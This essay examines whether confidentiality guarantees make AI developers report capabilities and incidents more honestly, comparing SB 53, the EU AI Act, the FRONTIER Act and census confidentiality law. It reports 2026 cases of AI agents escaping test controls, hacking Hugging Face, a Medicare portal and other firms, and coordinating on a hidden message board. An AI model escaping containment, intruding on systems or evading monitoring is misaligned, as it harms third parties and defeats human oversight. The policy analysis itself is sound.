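# Whether confidentiality guarantees make AI developers report capabilities and incidents more honestly

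## What honest reporting means and what a confidentiality guarantee can promise

Companies that build artificial intelligence know what people use their systems for, what the systems can do, and how they go wrong, and outsiders cannot easily find this out. Governments increasingly want this information in regular reports. A confidentiality guarantee is a promise, usually in law, that limits who may see such a report or what its recipient may use it for. Statistical offices make such promises to businesses that fill in their surveys, and aviation authorities make them to pilots who report their own mistakes. Some people now propose the same for AI, above all for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (several laws identify them by the computing power used in training). They expect companies to report more honestly if they have less to fear from their own reports.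 Critics reply that the public would know less about a technology that can hurt it, and that the reports might be no more honest.

In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was reviewing old records of its agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools). Its security team documented that one agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and had taken both public and non-public data. OpenAI then had to decide whom to tell, when, and how fully. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government tabled in parliament. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability", but it also disclosed that a model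 had got into the server and offered a briefing. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished its own investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The email may well have been accurate in every line. Candour is a harder standard, because it means volunteering true and complete information that may hurt the reporter. An accurate message can still arrive a month late, go to the wrong people, and carry a heading that suggests a flaw in the recipient's own server. Anthropic, a rival developer, notified the US government itself after a model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

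### Usage, capabilities and incidents

A usage report covers how many people and businesses use a system, and for what. It is sensitive largely because a breakdown by industry would show a developer's rivals which industries its customers are in. It could also put users' privacy at risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had already pseudonymised or aggregated.

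Capability reports describe what a model can do, including things its developer does not want it to do, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls these "capabilities of concern". Competitors can use a frank account of them to judge how far ahead a company is, and attackers can use it to decide which model is worth stealing. It may also prompt a regulator to restrict the model. Fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

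Incident reports cover events in which a system caused harm or could have. Those that could have caused harm but did not are called near misses, and they probably make up most of the total. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, most of the lessons will come from near misses, which no victim will complain about and which developers can most easily conceal.

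The law requires much less. California's SB 53, and laws modelled on it, require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and by Fischer and Presta's reading, no AI breakout up to November 2026 clearly met the definition. Incidents expose a company to lawsuits, bad press and regulators. They also reveal capabilities, because anyone who reads that an agent broke into a government portal learns that the model can do it.

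### Ways a report can fail

A developer can fall short of honesty in at least seven ways, and only one of them involves a lie.

- No report. A developer finds in its logs that an agent entered another company's server, decides that no law covers the case, and tells nobody.
- Late report. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked.
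- Unanswered items, which survey researchers call item nonresponse: leaving particular questions blank in a report that the respondent otherwise returns. A developer files the incident form but omits how many outside systems the agent reached.
- Vague wording. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about incident response, OpenAI answered that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs across key areas".
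- A convenient classification. A developer records a model's deception as the product of a test designed to provoke it, which takes the event outside California's definition.
- A false statement. A developer writes that a model failed a bioweapons test that it passed.
- Not looking. A developer puts no monitor on the agents its own staff use, and truthfully reports no incidents among them.

Some of these have innocent explanations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that deadlines which presume a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair point about full reports, but it doesn't justify silence, because a law can require a short notice at once and let the company amend it later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents. Blanks are also ambiguous,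 because a developer may not yet know how many users an incident harmed. Sidhu and colleagues describe a form on which the reporter must mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Using the same labels in other fields would distinguish what a developer doesn't know from what it is withholding.

To judge by older industries, the way companies classify problems deserves more suspicion, because it can let them avoid reporting without lying. Wei and Heim recount how American carmakers, facing unclear rules on which defect documents to hand over, denied that the problems under investigation concerned safety, though one later recalled cars for those same problems. They also cite research on US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints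 about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Honesty is harder to judge when a developer hasn't looked for problems, because it can be sincere about what it knows. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, borrows the term "dark figure", which refers to crimes that never enter police records. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the incidents it reported, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four. Partial monitoring may reflect cost and haste more than strategy. But companies do have an incentive to know less. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms which expect their incident documents to surface in litigation may deliberately keep fewer of them. A guarantee could weaken that motive, but it could not make a company pay for monitors it did not want anyway.

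### Why more reports need not mean more honesty

It is tempting to judge a reporting scheme by how many reports come in. Suppose that *N* incidents happen in a year, that the developer detects a share *d* of them, and that it reports a share *r* of those it detects. The number of reports is then

*R* = *N* × *d* × *r*

Honesty mainly affects *r*, but it also affects *d*, because a company can choose how hard to look. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 20 and reports 10. The next year it again has 100 incidents, but better monitoring catches 60, and it reports 20. Its reports have doubled, but the share of known incidents it reports has fallen from half to a third, and the number it knows about but doesn't report has risen from 10 to 40.

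It is hard to tell whether the wave of disclosures in 2026 came from better detection or greater candour. After OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company that summer, developers quickly identified similar incidents that, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), "had not been previously discovered or disclosed". That phrase covers both incidents the companies had not known about and incidents they had known about but not disclosed. Similarly, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues, and the six cases could have come from better searching, greater openness, or both.

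Public databases do not settle whether developers report honestly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of entries, and vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible than others, so a reader who took the counts at face value would penalise the companies that disclose the most. Missing disclosures are just as hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors. Where a filing omits the relevant risk, the comparison cannot show whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company did not disclose the cost.

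A better test is to take a list of incidents established by someone other than the developer and check what share of them the developer reported, how soon and how fully. Such lists are beginning to appear. *Deviant Machines* describes one that the research group Transluce built from public traces that developers did not control. It moved the earliest known activity of stray agents back from May 2026 to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025.

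### Five protections and the fears they answer

People often use "confidential" to mean any of five different things. Strictly speaking, a confidentiality guarantee covers only secrecy and limits on use, but proposals for AI often include the others too. A promise to keep information from journalists does little for a company that fears lawsuits.

Secrecy from the public means that the agency holding a report neither publishes it nor releases it on request. This addresses developers' fears that rivals will learn their trade secrets, attackers will find a weakness, or reporters will get a story. The agency can still read the report and act on it. Secrecy also covers only the report, so other people who know about the incident can still disclose it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the public learned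 of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached, as well as from the developers. A promise to keep a developer's report secret is worth less when the victim can publish its own account.

A use restriction limits a report to a stated purpose, such as statistics, and bars its use for enforcement. It addresses the fear that a regulator might read a frank answer and open a case. A similar rule can bind competitors. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum cautions that if taking part triggered a legal duty to report, companies would "rationally limit what they share". The Forum represents the companies that would gain from the protection,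 and it credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements without describing any, so its account is better evidence of what developers fear than of what works.

Developers may also worry that plaintiffs will use their reports against them in court. Legal privilege stops the parties to a lawsuit from demanding a document or using it as evidence. A use restriction may not give this protection, because a rule that binds only the agency does not prevent a plaintiff from asking the company for its own copy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies, on the advice of lawyers, bury the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and it gives examples from cyber insurance. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But the survey recorded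 what individual doctors said they would do, which is weak evidence of what a corporation with a legal department would do.

A safe harbour goes further and forgives. It is a promise of reduced or no penalty for conduct that someone reports on stated terms, and it answers the fear of punishment for the conduct itself. The terms carry most of the weight. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) the company must have found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, and serious or bad-faith cases fall outside. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes something narrower, protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. The narrower version forgives the telling and leaves the accident open to penalty. (Security researchers use the same term for the protection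 of outsiders who hunt for flaws in good faith, as in *FLARE-AI* (2026).)

Under confidentiality, the recipient knows who reported and keeps it secret, whereas under anonymity even the recipient doesn't know. Anonymity addresses the fear of retaliation, so it suits employees better than companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends that staff be able to send tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. Anonymity doesn't work for companies with a duty to report, because the regulator couldn't tell which of them had failed to do so. Wei and Heim find that mandatory systems for organisations are mostly open or confidential.

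None of the five requires reporting to be voluntary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that European aviation rules combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identities. In the Medicare case, a guarantee would not have spared OpenAI from telling the Australian government, which needed the report to repair its portal. The government was also the hardest party to tell, because it had the grievance.

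### Four views

Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fines deter the people whose reports would be most useful for learning. Much of the disagreement over AI reporting comes from whether people prioritize learning or accountability.

Those who want only statistics published favour the statistical-agency model, in which an agency collects identifiable data, limits how it can be used, and publishes only totals that identify no respondent, as US agencies do under a law called CIPSEA. Supporters of protected safety reporting want a channel that hides the reporter's identity and reduces penalties for what the reporter admits, so that others can learn from it. They usually cite aviation as a model. Advocates of public disclosure think that people exposed to these systems have a right to see the reports, and that outside readers catch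 problems a single agency misses. Those who favour audits with penalties expect honesty only when someone independent can check the developer's account and a false or missing report leaves the developer worse off than a true one.

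## What AI law already keeps confidential, and what developers reported in 2026

Some of the measures the four camps debate are already law. California has exempted AI developers' incident reports from public records requests since 1 January 2026, and European Union officials who handle such reports have a duty of secrecy. Officials in both places can still use a report in an enforcement case against the developer that filed it.

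| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may see it | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Lawmakers, the governor, state agencies and the federal government; the public is due only anonymised totals | No bar |
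| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models used in-house | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | The same office | Staff with a specific need to know | No bar |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Bodies that apply the Act, under a duty of secrecy | No bar |
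| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Bodies that apply the Act, under a duty of secrecy | No bar |

### California's SB 53

The act's full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The full text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

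- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

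A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Three of the four categories apply only after harm has happened, and lawmakers chose this deliberately. An analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". That amendment removed most near misses from the reporting duty, although most of the lessons would come from them.

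If an agent breaks into another company's server and copies some files, but takes no model weights, injures no one and does far less than a billion dollars of damage, only the deception category could apply. The developer can argue that the agent deceived only the company it broke into, not the developer itself, or that the agent was taking a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, but lawyers could differ on whether it is also designed to elicit evasion of the developer's monitoring. Even a plain case of deception must show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the act sets no measure for that. A developer that can defend its position on any one of these points has no duty to report.

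The same act defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its chapter on whistleblowers. There, the term includes the theft of model weights if it damages property, even when nobody is hurt, and it covers models below the computing threshold. This broader definition helps determine which employees the act protects but doesn't affect what their employer must report.

When an incident does qualify, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer may amend a report later. The law requires the state's form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete all four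 without mentioning how many outside systems its agents reached or how long they had been in them.

These reports, reports from employees and the summaries of risk from internal use are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which journalists and citizens can demand documents from the state. On the web page where it takes reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) invites developers and members of the public to submit both incidents and risk summaries "confidentially", but the act itself uses that word only for the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both the office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets,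 cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties for failing to report, though employees can bring their own suits under its whistleblower chapter. No clause prevents the attorney general from using an incident report in a suit for penalties or under another law. Of the five protections that people call confidentiality, California therefore gives developers only secrecy from the public, with no use restriction, legal privilege or safe harbour. That secrecy is of some use to a company worried about rivals or bad press, but almost none to one worried about being sued by the state.

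California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access to official documents. In SB 53, they justified confidentiality on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not argue that developers would report more honestly in private. Candour therefore doesn't seem to have been the reason for the secrecy, and it would be a little unfair to judge the clause as a failed attempt to encourage it.

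A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is allowed even if it turns out to be wrong. A large developer that makes a false statement or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

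The act treats capabilities differently from incidents. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. For models that only its own staff use, the developer sends the summary to the state, which does not publish it. A company's most capable systems are often unreleased, so the public does not see their assessments. The act requires developers to disclose a model's intended uses, but not how many people use it or what they actually use it for. Separate bills address usage data.

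The public should also learn something about the incident reports from 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start sending the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI is uneasy about the period before then. Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have once they reach an office where the public may not be able to see them.

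### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the act into practice. Ziosi defends the act's basic approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and then checks their claims, but writes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

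Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Her office announced at the time that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that a new office inside the state's financial regulator would oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duties during the incidents of 2026. Illinois's version is SB 315.

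The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires reports of less severe harms and has no 50-victim threshold. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

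A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A break-in by a stray agent fits the five-day category much better than it fits anything in SB 53. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and a developer could argue that a research model still in testing is not on any market.

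Article 73 sets similar deadlines for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. They report each incident to the national authorities of the country where it happened.

Article 78 keeps both kinds of report confidential. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and they may ask only for data they strictly need. The article also protects inspections, investigations and audits, so European confidentiality is also meant to help enforcement. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

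### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would replace the state rules with rules closer to Europe's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, the week the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. The bill's list of incidents resembles California's but drops most of its requirements that someone be hurt. Unauthorised access to model weights, a model's deception of its developer and loss of control of a model would all count even if no one was harmed. An agent that escaped from its test environment would probably qualify as a loss of control.

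According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would give the under secretary 180 days to set up a confidential way to report incidents. It would also exempt licensed outside verifiers' assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal counterpart of California's records law. The summary doesn't mention incident reports in that exemption. If the final text also left them out, a journalist could request an incident report, and the government would have to rely on general exemptions to withhold it, such as the one for confidential business information.

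The bill would not give the under secretary the power to subpoena a developer or demand its documents, so the government would depend on what the developer chose to report. It also leaves out the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. It would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, and so remove the only secrecy clause now in force in the United States before anyone had learned much from it.

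None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists nothing later as of early September. Committees approved several AI bills over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House under Democratic control.

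In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) report for Reuters that American developers are subject to a mix of older rules until Congress acts. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell anyone if there is no breach of personal data and no effect on investors or consumers.

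### The break-ins of 2026

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The public first learned of the incident, the largest involving AI that year, from Hugging Face, which published its account five days before OpenAI did.

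Much of the important detail came later, from outside. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them had joined the attack. California's short and plain statement might not have included either number.

In any case, no such statement was due, because the state held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho it had been a mistake to settle for it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In late August, OpenAI itself urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own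 cybersecurity incidents*). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had little to lose by making it, because it had already faced the embarrassment of disclosure and a stricter duty would have applied to its rivals as well.

Anthropic followed on 30 July, when it began to disclose that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Merken and Scarcella count three companies among the victims, and by 9 September Anthropic had added a fourth incident. In its own assessment, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' conduct reckless and found no attempt at concealment. No AI law required Anthropic to disclose any of this, and it called its own models' behaviour misaligned, a damaging admission for an AI company. This is the year's best example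 of candour without a confidentiality guarantee. Still, Anthropic looked for such incidents only after the Hugging Face case had raised questions about what else was in developers' logs.

Google was slower, and told the public about Gemini's three break-ins only when a newspaper asked. The laboratory that ran the test, the three victims and Google could all have known something about the break-ins, but none had a clear duty to publish it.

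The Medicare case shows how much depends on when a reporting deadline starts. California's starts at discovery, so even if a rule like SB 53 had covered the June breach, the time before OpenAI's security team documented it in August would not have counted toward the deadline. The delay after that is harder to excuse, because a 15-day deadline starting from the team's finding would probably have passed before OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

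The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents, identified by independent researchers, that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI. OpenAI's motive for its later disclosures is therefore hard to judge, because a company that expects outsiders to find its incidents has a good reason to publish them first, whether or not it values openness.

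### An investigation, a subpoena and a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an SB 53 report to investigate OpenAI. His office opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and about a month later subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena came as the company was revealing more rogue agent activity, and a day after news that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also ties the subpoena to a series of incidents.

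On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He said its poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR, 2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) gives the same core allegation, that a lack of safeguards led to the hack.

Hugging Face had already published when OpenAI disclosed the attack, so silence would not have kept it from the attorney general and might have added a charge of concealment to the complaint. I still expect companies' lawyers to tell each other that OpenAI was punished for its candour, because it was in court four months after disclosing. The later disclosures better support that worry. OpenAI found some of those incidents in its own records and told the public, and the state then widened its questions, though a subpoena might have turned up the same records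 anyway.

SB 53's secrecy would not have changed any of this. If the Hugging Face case had met the threshold and OpenAI had filed a full report within 15 days, journalists could not have obtained the report from the state, but the Office of Emergency Services could have given it to the attorney general the same day.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

What a company reports depends on what its staff feel able to write down and pass on. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why, and the Associated Press reported both accounts that month.

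OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

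Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. A company may have a legitimate rule about what information staff can share outside the company and how, and staff can break it with good intentions. The company may also enforce such a rule selectively. Whichever account is right, the case shows a gap in the law. SB 53 protects an employee who takes certain safety concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act, but not one who takes them to a private evaluator. LawAI points out that evaluators themselves have no protection from retaliation either. Yet in 2026 a private evaluator supplied some of the most useful facts about the year's largest incident, and it needed information from inside OpenAI to do so.

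The dismissals also suggest that a confidentiality guarantee given to a developer may not protect its employees. A guarantee that satisfied OpenAI's legal department would do nothing for a researcher who feared OpenAI. The corporate safe harbour that GovAI has proposed, or the Frontier Model Forum's agreement among companies, would have to be combined with measures that protect employees from their employer.

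### An almost untested promise

California offered developers confidentiality for a whole year, but hardly any seem to have had occasion to use it. The state judged that the Hugging Face case fell below the reporting threshold, and Fischer and Presta found no breakout up to November that clearly exceeded it. A developer could in principle have reported a lesser incident voluntarily, but the exemption from records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents and may not extend to anything less serious. A lawyer therefore could not safely have told a developer that a report of a near miss would stay secret, even though a promise of secrecy might matter most for such reports.

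Developers may have filed reports that nobody outside the government knows about. The exemption would hide those reports, which are the evidence needed to measure its effect. January's summary could show how many reports the office reviewed, but it will not identify who sent them and will give little indication of whether they were complete. A count of zero could mean that developers distrusted the promise of confidentiality or that nothing qualified.

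Developers sometimes publish damaging facts about their own systems without any confidentiality guarantee, as Anthropic did in July 2026 and OpenAI did through the autumn, so a guarantee is not a precondition for candour. They also sometimes stay quiet until somebody asks, as Google did. The lack of protection may not explain Google's silence, because Google also had no duty to report, and a company without that duty may say nothing for reasons that have little to do with fear. In all of these cases, the developers had neither a clear duty under AI law nor protection, so the cases can't show the separate effect of each.

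Other differences between the cases probably mattered more than secrecy. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could publish on its own, whereas the Australian government did not know and had to wait for an email. Anthropic disclosed while the subject was getting heavy news coverage. OpenAI's later cases came out under investigation, when omitting one could have been more dangerous than including it. All of these incidents eventually became public. The record is missing any that developers successfully concealed, which are the ones a confidentiality guarantee is supposed to get them to report.

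A fair test would compare developers who face the same reporting duty and the same chance of being caught, but only some of whom are promised confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act would not allow that comparison, because it would apply the same rule to every developer on the same day. It would still produce reports, since loss of control would count even without injury, and officials could compare the confidential reports with what victims and researchers found independently. Evidence from comparisons already made has to come from outside AI, from institutions that have promised confidentiality to reluctant informants for much longer.

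## The case for using reports only for statistics

Government statisticians have long had to persuade reluctant companies to report. In 1880 the head of the US census publicly denied a rumour that his office was passing manufacturers' returns to a commercial agency, as Anderson and Seltzer (2009) recount in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*. Over the following century such assurances became law, creating the statistical-agency model that some people now propose for AI.

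### From the pledge to the published total

Two federal laws protect the confidentiality of statistical data. Title 13 of the U.S. Code covers the Census Bureau. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which begins at section 3561 of Title 44, gives similar protection to data that other agencies collect for statistics. Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it in 2019. In practice, the model has five steps.

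1. The agency makes a pledge. It tells a company, before the company answers, that the answers will serve only statistics. If a statistical agency wants some data for another purpose, it must keep them separate and warn the public before collecting them.
2. The law bars every other use. Under CIPSEA an agency may release identifiable data for a non-statistical purpose only if the company consents and the head of the agency approves.
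3. Journalists and rivals cannot get the answers through the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court settled this for census data in 1982, and its reasoning probably covers CIPSEA too.
4. Staff who leak commit a crime. Under CIPSEA, a sworn employee or contractor who wilfully discloses protected data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.
5. The agency publishes only totals, and withholds any figure from which a reader could work out one company's answer.

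The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics may share identifiable business data with one another under written agreements, but the U.S. Code lets the recipients use the data only for statistical purposes.

Companies can still be required to answer. The census form in the Supreme Court's first big case on the subject stated that an act of Congress required the report. It then included this pledge: "It cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation." A company that has to answer can still choose how carefully to do so, and the pledge is meant to influence that choice.

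### How the courts tested the promise

Early in the twentieth century, when national regulators were still new, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated monopolies. The director refused because his office had promised secrecy. According to an account that Anderson and Seltzer quote, the dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with him. In 1909 Congress wrote the promise into law, in nearly the same words that Title 13 uses today.

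Half a century later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found a way around the confidentiality guarantee. Its investigators asked the Census Bureau for the returns of companies they suspected of antitrust violations. Ed Goldfield, an assistant director, refused and suggested that they copy the census questions onto their own form. They did not want to. Goldfield recalled in 1991 that they believed companies had filled in the census forms honestly because of the guarantee, and that the same questions from the FTC would be like asking companies to testify against themselves. When the investigators learned that the bureau encouraged companies to keep a copy of each form, they demanded those copies from the companies.

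The St. Regis Paper Company refused to hand over its copies, and the government sued, claiming $100 for each day of default. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the FTC. They held that Title 13 restricted only the officials who received the reports, and that the promise printed on the form could not extend the statute's protection. They added that Congress had written wider protection when it wanted to, as when it made a railroad's accident report inadmissible in a suit for damages over the accident. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, accused the government of "picayunish haggling" over the scope of its own promise.

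The Census Bureau took the dispute to Congress. Its director, Richard Scammon, told a House committee in 1962 that companies that feared the consequences of their answers would send in "just as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise". But Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted antitrust officials to see the original returns as well as the copies companies kept. He compared the existing arrangement to government departments playing "blind man's buff" with each other. Congress sided with Scammon. Since October 1962, Title 13 has made a company's retained copies "immune from legal process" and barred their use in any court or agency proceeding without the company's consent.

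The amendment leaves two gaps for AI developers. First, it protects the census form but not the facts on it, so the FTC may still ask a company for the same figures from its ordinary books. Second, CIPSEA has no clause about a company's own copies. A developer that reported to the Census Bureau could safely keep a copy, but one that reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics might be in the position St. Regis was in before the amendment.

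Twenty years later, two local governments tried to obtain records that the Census Bureau had promised to keep confidential. The 1980 census showed that Essex County, New Jersey, and Denver had lost population, and both believed the bureau had counted occupied homes as vacant. Essex County requested the bureau's address list under the Freedom of Information Act, and Denver sought similar records through a lawsuit. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against both. It reasoned that Congress had given the bureau no discretion to release raw data, so the records were exempt from disclosure under the Act and privileged in litigation.

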